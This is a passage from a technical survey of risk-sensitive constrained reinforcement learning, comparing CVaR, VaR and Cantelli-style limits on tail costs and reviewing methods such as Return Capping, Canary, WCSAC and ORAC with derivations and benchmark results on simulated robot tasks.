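*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) later tested the mixture on a task where maximising the mean and maximising the CVaR require different behaviour. A simulated lunar lander receives a random bonus for landing on the right. The bonus has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 100, so its worst fifth averages about −70. An agent should land on the right to maximise the mean, but on the left to maximise the CVaR at ε = 0.2. The mixture learned to land on the right.

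Luo and colleagues treat CVaR as an objective and note that constraining it is a different problem. The mixture would probably help a constrained agent less, because the expected reward in the Lagrangian already pulls the policy towards successful behaviour. The risk-neutral part could also break the limit wherever w is too low.

### Weighting each cost by its chance of ending in the tail

Two episodes can be identical up to some step and then end very differently, one in the tail and the other not. The standard estimator learns from the shared part only in the episode that ended badly. Kim and Min (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient*, instead weight each step's cost cₜ by a prediction:

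Qₜ = P(Z ≥ ν | everything up to and including step t)

where ν is the VaR. Suppose a step costs 10, and 30% of the episodes that reach this point end in the tail. The standard approach counts the cost as 10 in those episodes and 0 in the others. Kim and Min count it as 3 in all of them, which has the same mean but none of the noise from what happens later.

If no single cost has positive probability at ν, the reweighted costs give exactly the right total:

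ε × CVaR_ε(Z) = E[ Σₜ Qₜ cₜ ]

A model learns to predict Qₜ from past episodes. If the policy depends only on the current state, its only inputs are the time step, the next state and the gap between the cost so far and ν. An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm can then train on the reweighted costs, with a correction for how ν and the predictions change with the policy.

The condition on ν matters when the tail is flat. If 90% of maze episodes cost 32 and the rest cost less, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 32 = 28.8, which implies a CVaR of 28.8/0.05 = 576 instead of 32. Adding the missing term, ν(ε − P(Z ≥ ν)), corrects the value but makes the gradient zero again. The method is therefore better suited to reducing noise than to escaping a plateau.

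This remedy is the easiest to use in a constraint because Kim and Min already write it for costs. The agent can subtract (λ/ε) Qₜ cₜ from the reward at each step and otherwise train as usual, with the same correction for the moving threshold. *Predictive CVaR Q-learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) extended the idea from policy gradients to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. The new value function has a step-by-step recursion, so this algorithm also learns from every episode.

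### Capping good scores

Mead and colleagues keep all episodes but cap each episode's total score R at C, so the agent maximises E[min(R, C)]. They prove that when C equals the VaR of the best CVaR policy, any policy that maximises this average also maximises the CVaR. The objective is equivalent to the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with a fixed threshold, because min(R, C) is C minus the shortfall below C, so maximising its average minimises the expected shortfall.

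The right cap is unknown in advance, so the algorithm moves C towards the VaR of its current policy after each update. It never lets C fall below a chosen minimum, which prevents a flat tail. Mead and colleagues removed the maze's limit of 32 on lost points, so an agent that wandered for a whole episode scored about −161. They set the minimum cap at −151. A wandering episode then still counts as about −161, while any episode that reaches the goal without losing points to the guard counts as −151, so the agent has a reason to look for the goal by either route. As the policy improves and the cap rises, the points lost to the guard begin to matter.

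Their version of the maze is also harder because wandering is now worse than the short route even by CVaR, so a cautious agent can settle on the short route. They trained each method with six random seeds. One comparison method, CVaR-PPO, applies proximal policy optimisation to the worst episodes only. Proximal policy optimisation is a common policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update.

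| Method | Learned the long route | Learned the short route | Never learned to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return Capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Standard CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The comparison with the standard gradient does not isolate the effect of the cap, because Return Capping also used a learned value function and rewards for individual steps, both of which reduce noise. CVaR-PPO also uses both, so it is the fairer comparison.

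The results depended heavily on the minimum cap. In the maze, the theoretically correct cap, about −3.7, led agents to settle on the short route, because it gave them an incentive to shorten their path before they had found the safe one. In the lunar lander task, by contrast, a low minimum did not work reliably. Mead and colleagues instead used the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy, and training that policy took another 400,000 simulation steps. The CVaR of any existing policy is a valid minimum, since it can't exceed the VaR of the best policy, but the theory doesn't identify which valid minimum will work well in training.

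For a constraint, capping high scores means raising every cost below ν to ν. The agent minimises its main cost plus (λ/ε) × max(Z, ν). For fixed ν and λ, this has the same gradient as Chow and colleagues' penalty. Adding an upper bound on ν is useful because it stops ν from following the VaR onto a plateau, as in the accident example above.

### Adding quantile gradients

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* writes the CVaR objective as a weighted sum of two expressions for the same quantity:

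(1 − ω) × CVaR + ω × (average of the quantiles in the tail)

The sum equals CVaR for every ω between 0 and 1, but the two parts lead to different learning rules. The agent estimates the gradient of the first part in the standard way, from its worst episodes. For the second, it uses Hau and colleagues' result that a quantile, unlike CVaR, can be optimised step by step.

The algorithm learns a function v(s, u), the u-quantile of the future score from state s. After each transition, it draws a random level u′ between 0 and 1 and adds the reward to v(s′, u′), the u′-quantile at the next state. Since a quantile at a random level is a random draw from the distribution, this sum is a sample of the future score from s. If the sample is above the current estimate of v(s, u), the estimate rises by an amount proportional to u, and if it is below, the estimate falls by an amount proportional to 1 − u.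 These movements balance when a share u of the samples lies below the estimate.

This rule uses every transition in every episode, so the agent also learns from its successes. In the paper's tests, the combined method needed fewer episodes to learn than the standard CVaR gradient and consistently outperformed the earlier remedies. The method is approximate because the best policy for a quantile generally depends on the score so far, but the trained policy uses only the current state.

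The same identity holds for the safety cost, so λ could multiply the combined expression in a constrained problem. The agent would then need to learn the quantiles of the cost separately from the value of the reward. An inaccurate quantile function could update the policy in the wrong direction, so the designer would still have to check on complete episodes that the policy meets the limit.

### Sampling to evaluate a finished policy

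Checking a CVaR limit requires many samples, as does training under one, because most episodes contain little information about the tail. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a fixed policy. Its method assumes that the evaluator can start the simulator from any state and action and sample what happens next, without playing through the episode up to that point.

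The evaluator first tries every state–action pair equally often and fits a model to the results. From this model, the method computes an influence σ for each pair, which measures how much the randomness of one sample affects the CVaR estimate. If pair g receives a share w_g of N samples, the mean squared error is approximately

(1/N) × Σ σ_g² / w_g

This is smallest when each share is proportional to σ_g. If only one of ten pairs affects the tail, equal sampling has ten times the error of the best allocation.

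The pairs the policy visits most are not necessarily the most influential. On CliffWalking, a grid task in which the agent can fall off a cliff, the method's mean squared error was 41% lower than with sampling by estimated visit frequency and 76% lower than with complete episodes that used the same number of transitions. Bourigault and colleagues also tested a variant on language-model workflows in which a model reviews answers to financial questions over six calls. The variant's error was 2.4 to 3.4 times lower than that of complete runs.

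That variant averages the influence-based shares with shares based on visit frequency. This protects against undersampling a pair whose rare but severe outcome was missed in the initial round. With enough samples, the resulting error is at most twice that of the best allocation. The protection can still fail if a pair appears both harmless and rarely visited in the initial round.

For a constrained agent, such an estimate could show whether a trained policy meets its CVaR limit, or supply the CVaR value used to update λ. It does not provide a gradient for θ, and each new policy requires a new estimate.

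## Small violation limits: indicator, CVaR and Cantelli constraints compared

If the cost may exceed its limit in only 2% of episodes, a batch of 100 episodes contains about two violations to learn from, and fewer once the policy is safe. The remedies in the previous section get more information out of these violations. *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) avoids relying on them. Its method, Canary, uses only the mean and variance of the cost, which ordinary episodes also help to estimate. The paper compares Canary with two other ways of enforcing P(Z > ℓ) ≤ ε.

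### Three constraints for one requirement

The indicator constraint requires the mean of the indicator (1 if Z exceeds ℓ and 0 otherwise) to be at most ε. It is exact, but the agent has to exceed ℓ to learn anything from it, and an episode that ends just below ℓ gets the same value as one with no cost.

The CVaR constraint, CVaR_ε(Z) ≤ ℓ, is stricter because CVaR is never below VaR. The agent learns from its worst ε share of episodes, whether or not they break the limit.

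The Cantelli constraint uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of Z:

ℓ − μ ≥ σ √(1/ε − 1)

A fourth option is to constrain the VaR itself. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022) did this in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* by learning the distribution of the cumulative cost. Tangri and Calliess did not test this option.

### Deriving the Cantelli condition

Let t = ℓ − μ be the margin between the mean and the limit, and suppose it is positive. If Z reaches ℓ, then (Z − μ + u)² is at least (t + u)² for any u ≥ 0. A quantity that is never negative can reach a given level with a probability of at most its mean divided by that level, so

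P(Z ≥ ℓ) ≤ E[(Z − μ + u)²] / (t + u)² = (σ² + u²) / (t + u)²

The right-hand side is smallest at u = σ²/t, which gives Cantelli's inequality:

P(Z ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²)

Requiring this bound to be at most ε gives t² ≥ σ²(1/ε − 1). Taking the square root gives the Cantelli constraint. Canary uses the squared form, which a mean μ far above ℓ would also satisfy, so it adds the constraint μ ≤ ℓ.

Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with finite variance. *Between Chebyshev and Cantelli* (Pinelis, 2010) notes that it cannot be improved without further assumptions, because a two-valued distribution attains it. For example, a cost of 100 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 21.8. At ε = 0.05 the multiplier is √19 = 4.36, and 5 + 4.36 × 21.8 = 100.

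For most other distributions, the required margin is much larger than necessary. The table gives the margin in standard deviations for a normally distributed cost and for a heavy-tailed one, Student's t with three degrees of freedom. The figures for the exact limit and CVaR follow from formulas in *Risk, VaR, CVaR and their associated Portfolio Optimizations* (Shaw, 2011).

| ε | Exact limit, normal | CVaR, normal | Exact limit, Student's t | CVaR, Student's t | Cantelli, any distribution |
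|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.64 | 2.06 | 1.36 | 2.24 | 4.36 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 2.62 | 4.04 | 9.95 |
| 0.0001 | 3.72 | 3.96 | 12.8 | 19.3 | 100 |

At ε = 0.0001, only a policy whose cost hardly varies relative to its distance from the limit can satisfy the Cantelli constraint.

### How the feasible sets nest

The weights that CVaR puts on outcomes, 1/ε for the worst ε share and 0 for the rest, have a mean of 1 and a variance of at most 1/ε − 1. The difference between CVaR and μ is the covariance of the weights with the cost, and a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. Therefore

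VaR_ε(Z) ≤ CVaR_ε(Z) ≤ μ + σ √(1/ε − 1)

Every policy that satisfies the Cantelli constraint thus satisfies the CVaR constraint, and therefore the exact constraint. For the three-outcome cost used earlier (0, 10 and 100, with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02), the levels at ε = 0.05 are 10 for the exact constraint, 46 for CVaR and 64.5 for Cantelli. With a cost limit of 25, the policy satisfies only the exact constraint. With a limit of 50 it also satisfies the CVaR constraint, and with a limit of 70 it satisfies all three.

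Li (2016) reports in *Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures* that the right-hand side is the largest CVaR any distribution with the given mean and standard deviation can have. When only those two numbers are known, enforcing a CVaR limit therefore means enforcing the Cantelli constraint. Li extended the formula to all spectral measures by replacing 1/ε with the integral of φ². The multiplier on the standard deviation is 4.36 for CVaR at 0.05 and 2.18 for an equal mixture of the mean and that CVaR.

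The Cantelli level μ + σ √(1/ε − 1) violates monotonicity, as does the mean plus a multiple of the variance. With ℓ = 25 and ε = 0.05, a policy whose cost is always 20 satisfies the constraint. If the cost drops to zero in one episode in ten, the level rises to 18 + 4.36 × 6 = 44, so the better policy violates the constraint.

### Noise as the violation limit shrinks

The advantage of the Cantelli constraint is that its estimates can be less noisy. Tangri and Calliess measure noise by relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. They call a method stable if, for a fixed policy, the relative variances of the constraint value and its gradient stay bounded as ε approaches zero.

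The earlier variance calculation for the CVaR gradient carries over to any estimate to which only a share q of episodes contributes. If the contributions have mean m and mean square Rm², the relative variance over N episodes is

(R/q − 1) / N

Since R is at least 1, the noise depends mainly on qN, the expected number of contributing episodes. With p for the violation probability and f for the probability of any cost at all, the three constraints compare as follows:

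| Constraint | Contributing episodes | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Z > ℓ | pN |
| CVaR | Z > VaR | εN |
| Cantelli | Z > 0 | fN |

With R = 2 and 1,000 episodes, the standard error of the CVaR gradient is 31% of the gradient's size at ε = 0.02 and 141% at ε = 0.001. For the Cantelli gradient, it is 3% at any ε if every episode has some cost and R is again 2. *BCPPO* (2026) has the same factor of 1/(εN) in its bound on the error of the CVaR gradient. It avoids this factor by using the spread of an ensemble instead of the tail, but this adds a bias that more episodes do not remove.

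Besides costs that are never negative, the comparison rests on four assumptions:

- The limit ℓ and the VaR are positive, and no single cost equal to the VaR has positive probability.
- R has an upper bound that does not depend on ε, p or f.
- The mean and the second moment do not nearly cancel each other in the Cantelli constraint.
- The distance between the constraint value and its limit stays in proportion to the part that the agent estimates from samples.

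The last assumption explains why the relative error is larger for the gradient than for the constraint value. The CVaR constraint value is VaR − ℓ plus the mean excess over the VaR. If the excess is small compared with the distance to the limit, noise in the tail hardly affects the total. For a cost spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the mean excess is only ε/2. With ε = 0.01, 1,000 episodes and a CVaR 0.1 below the limit, the standard error of the constraint value is about 2% of that distance. The gradient has no fixed part like VaR − ℓ, so its standard error is at least 31% of its size. An agent can therefore have an accurate estimate of its distance to the limit but a poor estimate of how to change its policy.

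The bound on R is the most demanding assumption. Suppose every episode has a cost of 1, but one in 1,000 also has an accident that adds 1,000. Every episode contributes to the Cantelli estimate, so f = 1. But accidents account for almost all of the second moment, so R is about 1,000 and the estimate is about as noisy as a direct count of accidents. A cost in every episode helps only if ordinary episodes carry information about the tail. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that the advantage also disappears if costs are so rare that f is at most ε.

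### The squared cost as a sum over steps

To use the Cantelli constraint in an actor-critic method, the agent needs the gradient of the variance, and hence of E[Z²]. The square of an episode's total cost is not a sum of separate step costs, because it contains products of costs from different steps. Tangri and Calliess solve this by adding the cost so far, yₜ, to the state. Without discounting,

Z² = Σₜ (cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ)

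If three steps cost 1, 0 and 3, for example, their contributions are 1, 0 and 9 + 2 × 1 × 3 = 15, which add up to 4² = 16. An ordinary critic can learn to predict this sum the same way it predicts the cost.

The variance also contains μ², which no step cost can represent because it is a product of two averages. Canary estimates μ and squares the estimate, which introduces a bias proportional to 1/N.

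Canary builds on CPO, which allows only a small change in the policy at each update. Within that range, it does one of three things:

1. If it can satisfy both the Cantelli constraint and μ ≤ ℓ, it maximises the reward subject to both.
2. If it can satisfy only μ ≤ ℓ, it reduces the Cantelli violation as far as possible while keeping to that limit.
3. If it cannot satisfy even μ ≤ ℓ, it ignores the reward and lowers the mean cost.

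### Results on three tasks

Tangri and Calliess trained Canary and four other methods with ε = 0.02 and 30 random seeds on three simulated tasks. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery, and the cost is the energy it uses. In PointGoal, a robot moves to a target while avoiding hazardous areas. In IcyLake, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid and incurs a cost of 1 for each visit to an icy tile. The cost limits were 150, 100 and 5.5, respectively.

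The baselines were unconstrained PPO, CPO with the indicator constraint, and two methods with a CVaR constraint, CPPO and CVaR-CPO. CPPO adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, while CVaR-CPO combines CPO with a critic that learns the distribution of the cost. The table gives the violation rate in the second half of training and, in brackets, the share of runs that kept this rate at or below 2%.

| Method | EcoAnt violations | EcoAnt reward | PointGoal violations | PointGoal reward | IcyLake violations | IcyLake reward |
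|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% (100%) | 81 | 1.1% (87%) | 4.0 | 1.6% (87%) | 0.67 |
| PPO | 69.4% (0%) | 1,321 | 51.2% (0%) | 69.0 | 30.8% (0%) | 1.00 |
| CPO, indicator | 3.0% (0%) | 203 | 6.0% (0%) | 12.1 | 4.1% (7%) | 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8% (3%) | 48 | 4.5% (47%) | 7.3 | 35.4% (0%) | 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% (0%) | 123 | 1.5% (87%) | 6.4 | 2.0% (53%) | 0.93 |

Canary had the lowest average violation rate on every task, and its rate varied least during the second half of training. An earlier version of the paper, from February 2026, called the method VaR-CPO, used five seeds, and reported no constraint violations during training in feasible environments. In the September version, which used a revised algorithm and more seeds, 8 of Canary's 90 runs exceeded the 2% limit.

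The CVaR methods failed because the algorithms did not enforce their constraint, not because a CVaR limit is too lenient. A policy that exceeds ℓ in 3.8% of episodes has a VaR above ℓ at ε = 0.02, so its CVaR is above ℓ too. This failure is consistent with the analysis of noise. In a separate test on IcyLake, the relative variances of the indicator and CVaR estimates grew as ε shrank, while those of the Cantelli estimates stayed flat.

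Poor tuning is unlikely to explain CPPO's high violation rates. Tangri and Calliess tried 12 settings for CPPO, and on IcyLake all of them led to violation rates of 32% to 37%, even with the multiplier at its maximum. They did not run a search like this for any other method, so the results for CVaR-CPO are less conclusive.

### The price of conservatism

On EcoAnt, Canary earned 6% of PPO's reward and 40% of CPO's, but CPO missed the target by one percentage point. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO was safe in as many runs as Canary and had a higher average reward, though the difference in reward was within statistical uncertainty. A designer could set a stricter target for CPO, such as 1%, to bring its violation rate below 2%. Since the table covers only a target of 2%, it does not show which method earns the most reward at equal safety.

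Canary had low violation rates on EcoAnt and PointGoal even though every run on these two tasks broke the Cantelli constraint. At ε = 0.02, the constraint requires a margin of √49 = 7 standard deviations, but the median margin was 6.1 on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. By Cantelli's inequality, these margins guarantee violation rates of at most 2.6% and 3.8%. The actual rates were lower because the cost distributions were milder than the worst case. On IcyLake, 22 of the 30 runs ended strictly inside the constraint, so they gave up reward that even the Cantelli constraint would have allowed.

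The distributions were still far from normal. A normally distributed cost with the same margins would exceed the limit about once in a billion episodes on EcoAnt and once in ten million on PointGoal. The actual rates were about two million times higher on EcoAnt and 30,000 times higher on PointGoal. Assuming a normal distribution would have allowed a much smaller margin but given no protection against such heavy tails.

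### Estimation error and heavy tails

Tangri and Calliess also prove a bound on how far a single update can break the Cantelli constraint. The bound ignores errors in the estimated moments and in the critic, and it grows without limit as the cost discount factor approaches 1. They set this factor to 1 in their experiments, so the bound gives no guarantee for those results.

Cantelli's inequality requires the true mean and variance. Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015) point out in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance* that substituting estimates can be unreliable. They extend an earlier one-dimensional bound to several dimensions. The earlier bound limits the probability that the next observation lies far from the sample mean in either direction. For a distance of seven sample standard deviations, the bound is 3.0% after 100 episodes, compared with 2.0% if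 the true moments are known. After N episodes, the bound is at least 1/(N + 1), so certifying a violation probability of 0.1% takes at least 999 episodes, however large the margin.

The variance is especially hard to estimate when tails are heavy. *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling* (2012) explains that the error of a sample variance depends on the kurtosis, which is based on the fourth power of deviations from the mean. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has finite variance but infinite kurtosis, so the usual standard error of the sample variance does not exist.

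If a sample contains no accidents, the estimates used in both the Cantelli and CVaR constraints will be too low. In the example where each episode has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, a batch of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing none. The sample standard deviation is then zero, and the policy appears to satisfy the Cantelli constraint for any limit above 1 and any ε.

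## Simulated and walking robots trained under tail-cost limits

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on PointGoal, a task from the Safety-Gymnasium collection. A simulated robot drives to a target among hazards, whose positions change at every reset. It senses its distance from surrounding objects through readings like those of a laser scanner. Its reward rises as it approaches the target, and each time step inside a hazard adds 1 to the cost. In the Button tasks, the robot must press the correct button while avoiding moving obstacles. In another group of tasks, legged robots run, and each time step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost. The usual cost limit is 25, so a robot may break the rule in 2.5% of a full episode of 1,000 time steps.

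### A tail estimate for every state and action

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), published in 2021, was an early deep learning method with a CVaR limit. It extends soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic method that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions random. Its cost critic predicts the distribution of Z(s, a), the discounted cost still to come after action a in state s, instead of just the mean. The first version assumed this distribution was normal, so at ε = 0.05 the CVaR was the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. A later version learned the distribution's quantiles and averaged the highest ones to estimate the CVaR.

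In the form that McCarthy and colleagues give, the policy maximises

Q(s, a) − λ (CVaR_ε[Z(s, a)] − ℓ)

averaged over states from past experience, where Q is the predicted reward. The same predicted CVaR drives the updates of λ. A trust-region method that Kim and Oh published in 2022 works with the CVaR of the whole trajectory's cost. It approximates how this CVaR responds to a small change in the policy, and keeps each update small enough for the approximation to remain useful.

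WCSAC measures the tail of the future cost from one state, which can differ greatly from the tail over all episodes. Suppose one layout in ten forces a cost of 100, the other nine cost nothing, and the robot can see which layout it faces. The cost is certain within each layout, so the CVaR from each starting state equals that layout's cost, and the average over starting states is 10. Over all episodes, the CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 100. The average never exceeds the CVaR over all episodes, because CVaR is concave in the distribution. In navigation tasks where every episode has a new layout, the critic's tail estimate may therefore leave out much of the difference between good and bad episodes.

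The critic also does not account for cost the robot has already incurred, unless the state includes the remaining budget, as in Chow and colleagues' method. Discounting shrinks the measured cost too, so at a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted value of only 2.5.

### Optimistic exploration

A robot that overestimates the cost of an unfamiliar route may never try it. McCarthy and colleagues' method, ORAC, keeps WCSAC's constraint but changes how the robot collects experience. It trains several critics from different starting weights and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. For exploration, it adds a multiple of the disagreement to the predicted reward and subtracts one from each predicted cost quantile. It then shifts the policy's average action in the direction that increases

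optimistic reward − λ′ × optimistic CVaR of cost

within a bound that keeps exploration close to the current policy. The weight λ′ is λ minus the gap between the limit and the optimistic CVaR, and never falls below zero. Where the robot appears to have room under its limit, it therefore gives more weight to reward.

McCarthy and colleagues tested ORAC in a version of the guarded maze with a separate safety cost. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long route always costs 4. The cost limit is 5, with CVaR taken at ε = 0.05. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short route has a mean cost of 4.7 but a CVaR of 20, so only the long route meets the CVaR limit. WCSAC learned the long route in 60% of runs and ORAC in all of them. With a guard in 10% of episodes, WCSAC learned it in 30% of runs and ORAC in 80%. SAC with a limit on the mean always learned the short route,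 as expected. A small bonus in the maze also encouraged agents to explore towards the long route, so the success rates might be lower without it.

Two Safety-Gymnasium tasks used episodes shortened to 400 steps and a limit of 10. The table shows the runs at ε = 0.25.

| Method | PointGoal1 reward | Mean cost | Worst-quarter cost | PointButton1 reward | Mean cost | Worst-quarter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
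| SAC, limit on the mean | 35.1 | 15.5 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| WCSAC | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| ORAC | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |

The CVaR limit greatly reduced cost for a small loss of reward on PointGoal1 and a larger one on PointButton1, but it did not make the tail thinner relative to the mean. On PointGoal1, the worst quarter of episodes had twice the mean cost under the mean limit and about 2.6 times the mean cost under ORAC's CVaR limit. The CVaR-limited agents had lower costs throughout the distribution, so a mean limit of about 4 might have worked just as well. McCarthy and colleagues did not test one, and their mean-limited agent exceeded even its own limit. The differences in reward between WCSAC and ORAC were small compared with the variation between runs.

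Reward fell much more in CityLearn, a simulation in which an agent heats and cools a building through occasional power cuts. The reward reflects demand on the electricity grid. At ε = 0.05 and a limit of 720, ORAC had a CVaR of 703 and a reward of −1,299, compared with 861 and −606 for the mean-limited agent. WCSAC had almost the same CVaR as ORAC but a lower reward, −1,418.

### Updating the multiplier from completed episodes

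If WCSAC's critic underestimates the tail, λ stays too low and the policy may keep breaking the limit. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* therefore updates λ from the CVaR of the undiscounted costs of recently completed episodes, so λ responds to differences between layouts. The critic's predictions for each state still determine which actions the policy learns to avoid, so an inaccurate critic can penalize the wrong actions even when λ is right.

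The "Langevin" part of the method adds random noise to the updates of several reward critics, which keeps their predictions diverse and helps them escape poor solutions. The cost critic does not use this noise because adding it there made training less stable.

The paper also bounds the error of the predicted CVaR. If δ is the root-mean-square error of the predicted quantiles, the CVaR is off by at most δ/√ε. The factor 1/√ε is 1.4 at ε = 0.5, 4.5 at ε = 0.05 and 32 at ε = 0.001. In principle, a designer could subtract this bound from the limit, but δ depends on the unknown true distribution. The experiments use the original limit.

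On ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, the method had the lowest mean cost in seven, including all six running tasks. Its advantage was less clear in navigation. On PointGoal1, it earned a reward of 11.0 at a mean cost of 16.9, while SAC with a limit on mean cost earned 15.0 at a cost of 20.0. In a driving simulator with a cost limit of 0.1, every method exceeded the limit, though this one had the lowest average cost.

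These figures provide little information about rare failures because they are mean costs and the constraint used ε = 0.5, which covers the worst half of episodes. For an exponential tail, a policy that exactly meets such a limit still exceeds it in 18% of episodes. Other benchmarks have used even milder settings. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) compared its own method with WCSAC at a level of 0.9, which it called almost risk-neutral and WCSAC's best setting for both reward and cost.

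### The worst tenth of episodes in running and navigation

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail directly after training, with 100 episodes per policy. They called a policy tail-safe if its worst ten episodes averaged no more than 25. After finding that standard mean-limited methods failed this test in navigation, they tried four kinds of stricter constraint:

- a critic that predicts whether the robot can stay out of danger
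- a state that includes the remaining cost budget
- a multiplier driven by the CVaR of recent episodes
- a cost critic that predicts quantiles for each state and action

None produced a tail-safe policy on PointGoal1. As the penalty grew, reward fell towards zero while the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130.

They then adapted ORAC into OQ-SAC and compared it with SAC under a mean limit. OQ-SAC penalises the worst quarter of predicted costs, but it keeps the penalty weight λ fixed during training, so it has no mechanism for enforcing the limit.

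| Task | OQ-SAC reward | Worst-tenth cost | Mean-limited SAC reward | Worst-tenth cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper (running) | 2,877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant (running) | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d (running) | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 |
| PointButton1 (navigation) | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 |
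| CarButton1 (navigation) | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 |

A running robot can meet its limit and still earn most of the reward by staying just below the permitted speed. In a separate test of OQ-SAC, all 200 HalfCheetah episodes met the limit, with a median reward of 2,931, but only 7% of PointButton1 episodes did. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a robot can control tail costs when low-cost, high-reward episodes are common. They present this only as a pattern in eight tasks, since every success was in running and every failure in navigation.

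They also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, the reward stayed near 27 while the average cost of the worst tenth rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen, the reward fell to 6.8 and the tail cost rose to 397. This test used one training run per setting and the same λ for all of them, so some of the increase may come from a penalty too weak for the harder layouts.

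The tail penalty was not essential to the successes. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, a version of OQ-SAC that penalised the mean cost was also tail-safe in every run. Lowering the limit on the mean cost produced tail-safe running policies too, though only in single runs. If nearly every episode can be safe, a strict enough limit on the mean can also control the tail.

In contrast to the navigation failures, ORAC's worst quarter of episodes on PointGoal1 had an average cost of just 10. McCarthy and colleagues tested ORAC with shorter episodes, a faster simulation and five million training steps, compared with one million for OQ-SAC, and they measured a wider tail. Nobody has shown which of these differences matters most. It is too early to conclude that safe navigation with a high reward is impossible.

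### Limits on the risk of a single step

A designer can also apply the risk measure to each step's value and leave the episode total alone. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, do this for the family of measures

ρ(Z) = min over t of { t + E[g(Z − t)] }

where g is a convex penalty on outcomes above t. With g(x) = x⁺/ε, this is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for CVaR. With g(x) = (exp(βx) − 1)/β, it is the entropic risk measure.

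The constraint limits the CVaR of a quantity v(s, a), such as the robot's speed, over states and actions drawn from the policy's visit distribution. This distribution weights each state-action pair by its discounted share of the robot's time. For speed at ε = 0.05, the constraint limits the average speed over the fastest 5% of steps.

A limit on per-step CVaR does not control the tail of episode costs. Suppose each violation costs 1, and one policy breaks a rule at all 1,000 steps of one episode in ten, while another breaks it at 100 evenly spread steps of every episode. Both break it in 10% of their steps, so they have the same per-step CVaR. But at ε = 0.1, the CVaR of the total episode cost is 1,000 for the first policy and 100 for the second.

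A tail limit on per-step cost is mathematically easier to handle than one on an episode's total cost. For a fixed threshold t, the expression t + (v − t)⁺/ε is itself a per-step cost. Its mean is linear in the visit distribution, and the visit distributions of all policies form a convex set. If some policy strictly satisfies the limit, the optimum can therefore be found with a Lagrange multiplier, without a duality gap. This argument fails for episode totals because the visit distribution does not determine how costs combine within episodes. Adding the running total to the state makes the argument valid again for a fixed threshold.

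The threshold t also has to be chosen. Lee and colleagues prove that their method can choose t first, and then the multiplier and policy, without worsening the best achievable result. This holds if, for every t in some range around the best one, some policy keeps the tail cost strictly below its limit. When the policy is a neural network, there is a small error that depends on how closely the network can approximate any policy.

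They leave open whether duality always holds when the method chooses t together with the policy. Duality fails in the earlier example of a cautious and a risky policy if the agent chooses between the two afresh at every step. The best mixture that meets the limit has a main cost of 9 per step, but the full Lagrangian still gives 5. The result therefore depends on choosing t before λ.

In practice, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy with PPO and updating t and λ. PPO maximises, at each step,

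reward + λ (c − t − (v − t)⁺/ε)

where c is the limit. Lee and colleagues prove that the updates of t and λ approach a stationary point, assuming that PPO's errors stay bounded. A stationary point is not necessarily the best solution.

They compared the method with PPO without any constraint on four navigation tasks.

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, CVaR limit | Reward, PPO | Reward, CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
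| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The constrained robot's reward was 89% lower than PPO's on Button, 35% lower on Circle and 38% lower on Goal. On Push its reward was higher than PPO's, but PPO had barely learned that task. A robot that hardly moves may also have zero cost, so zero cost on Button is much less impressive than on Circle and Goal.

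The figures are averages over the last ten evaluation episodes. A robot that incurred some cost in a quarter of its episodes would still have a 6% chance of incurring none in ten episodes.

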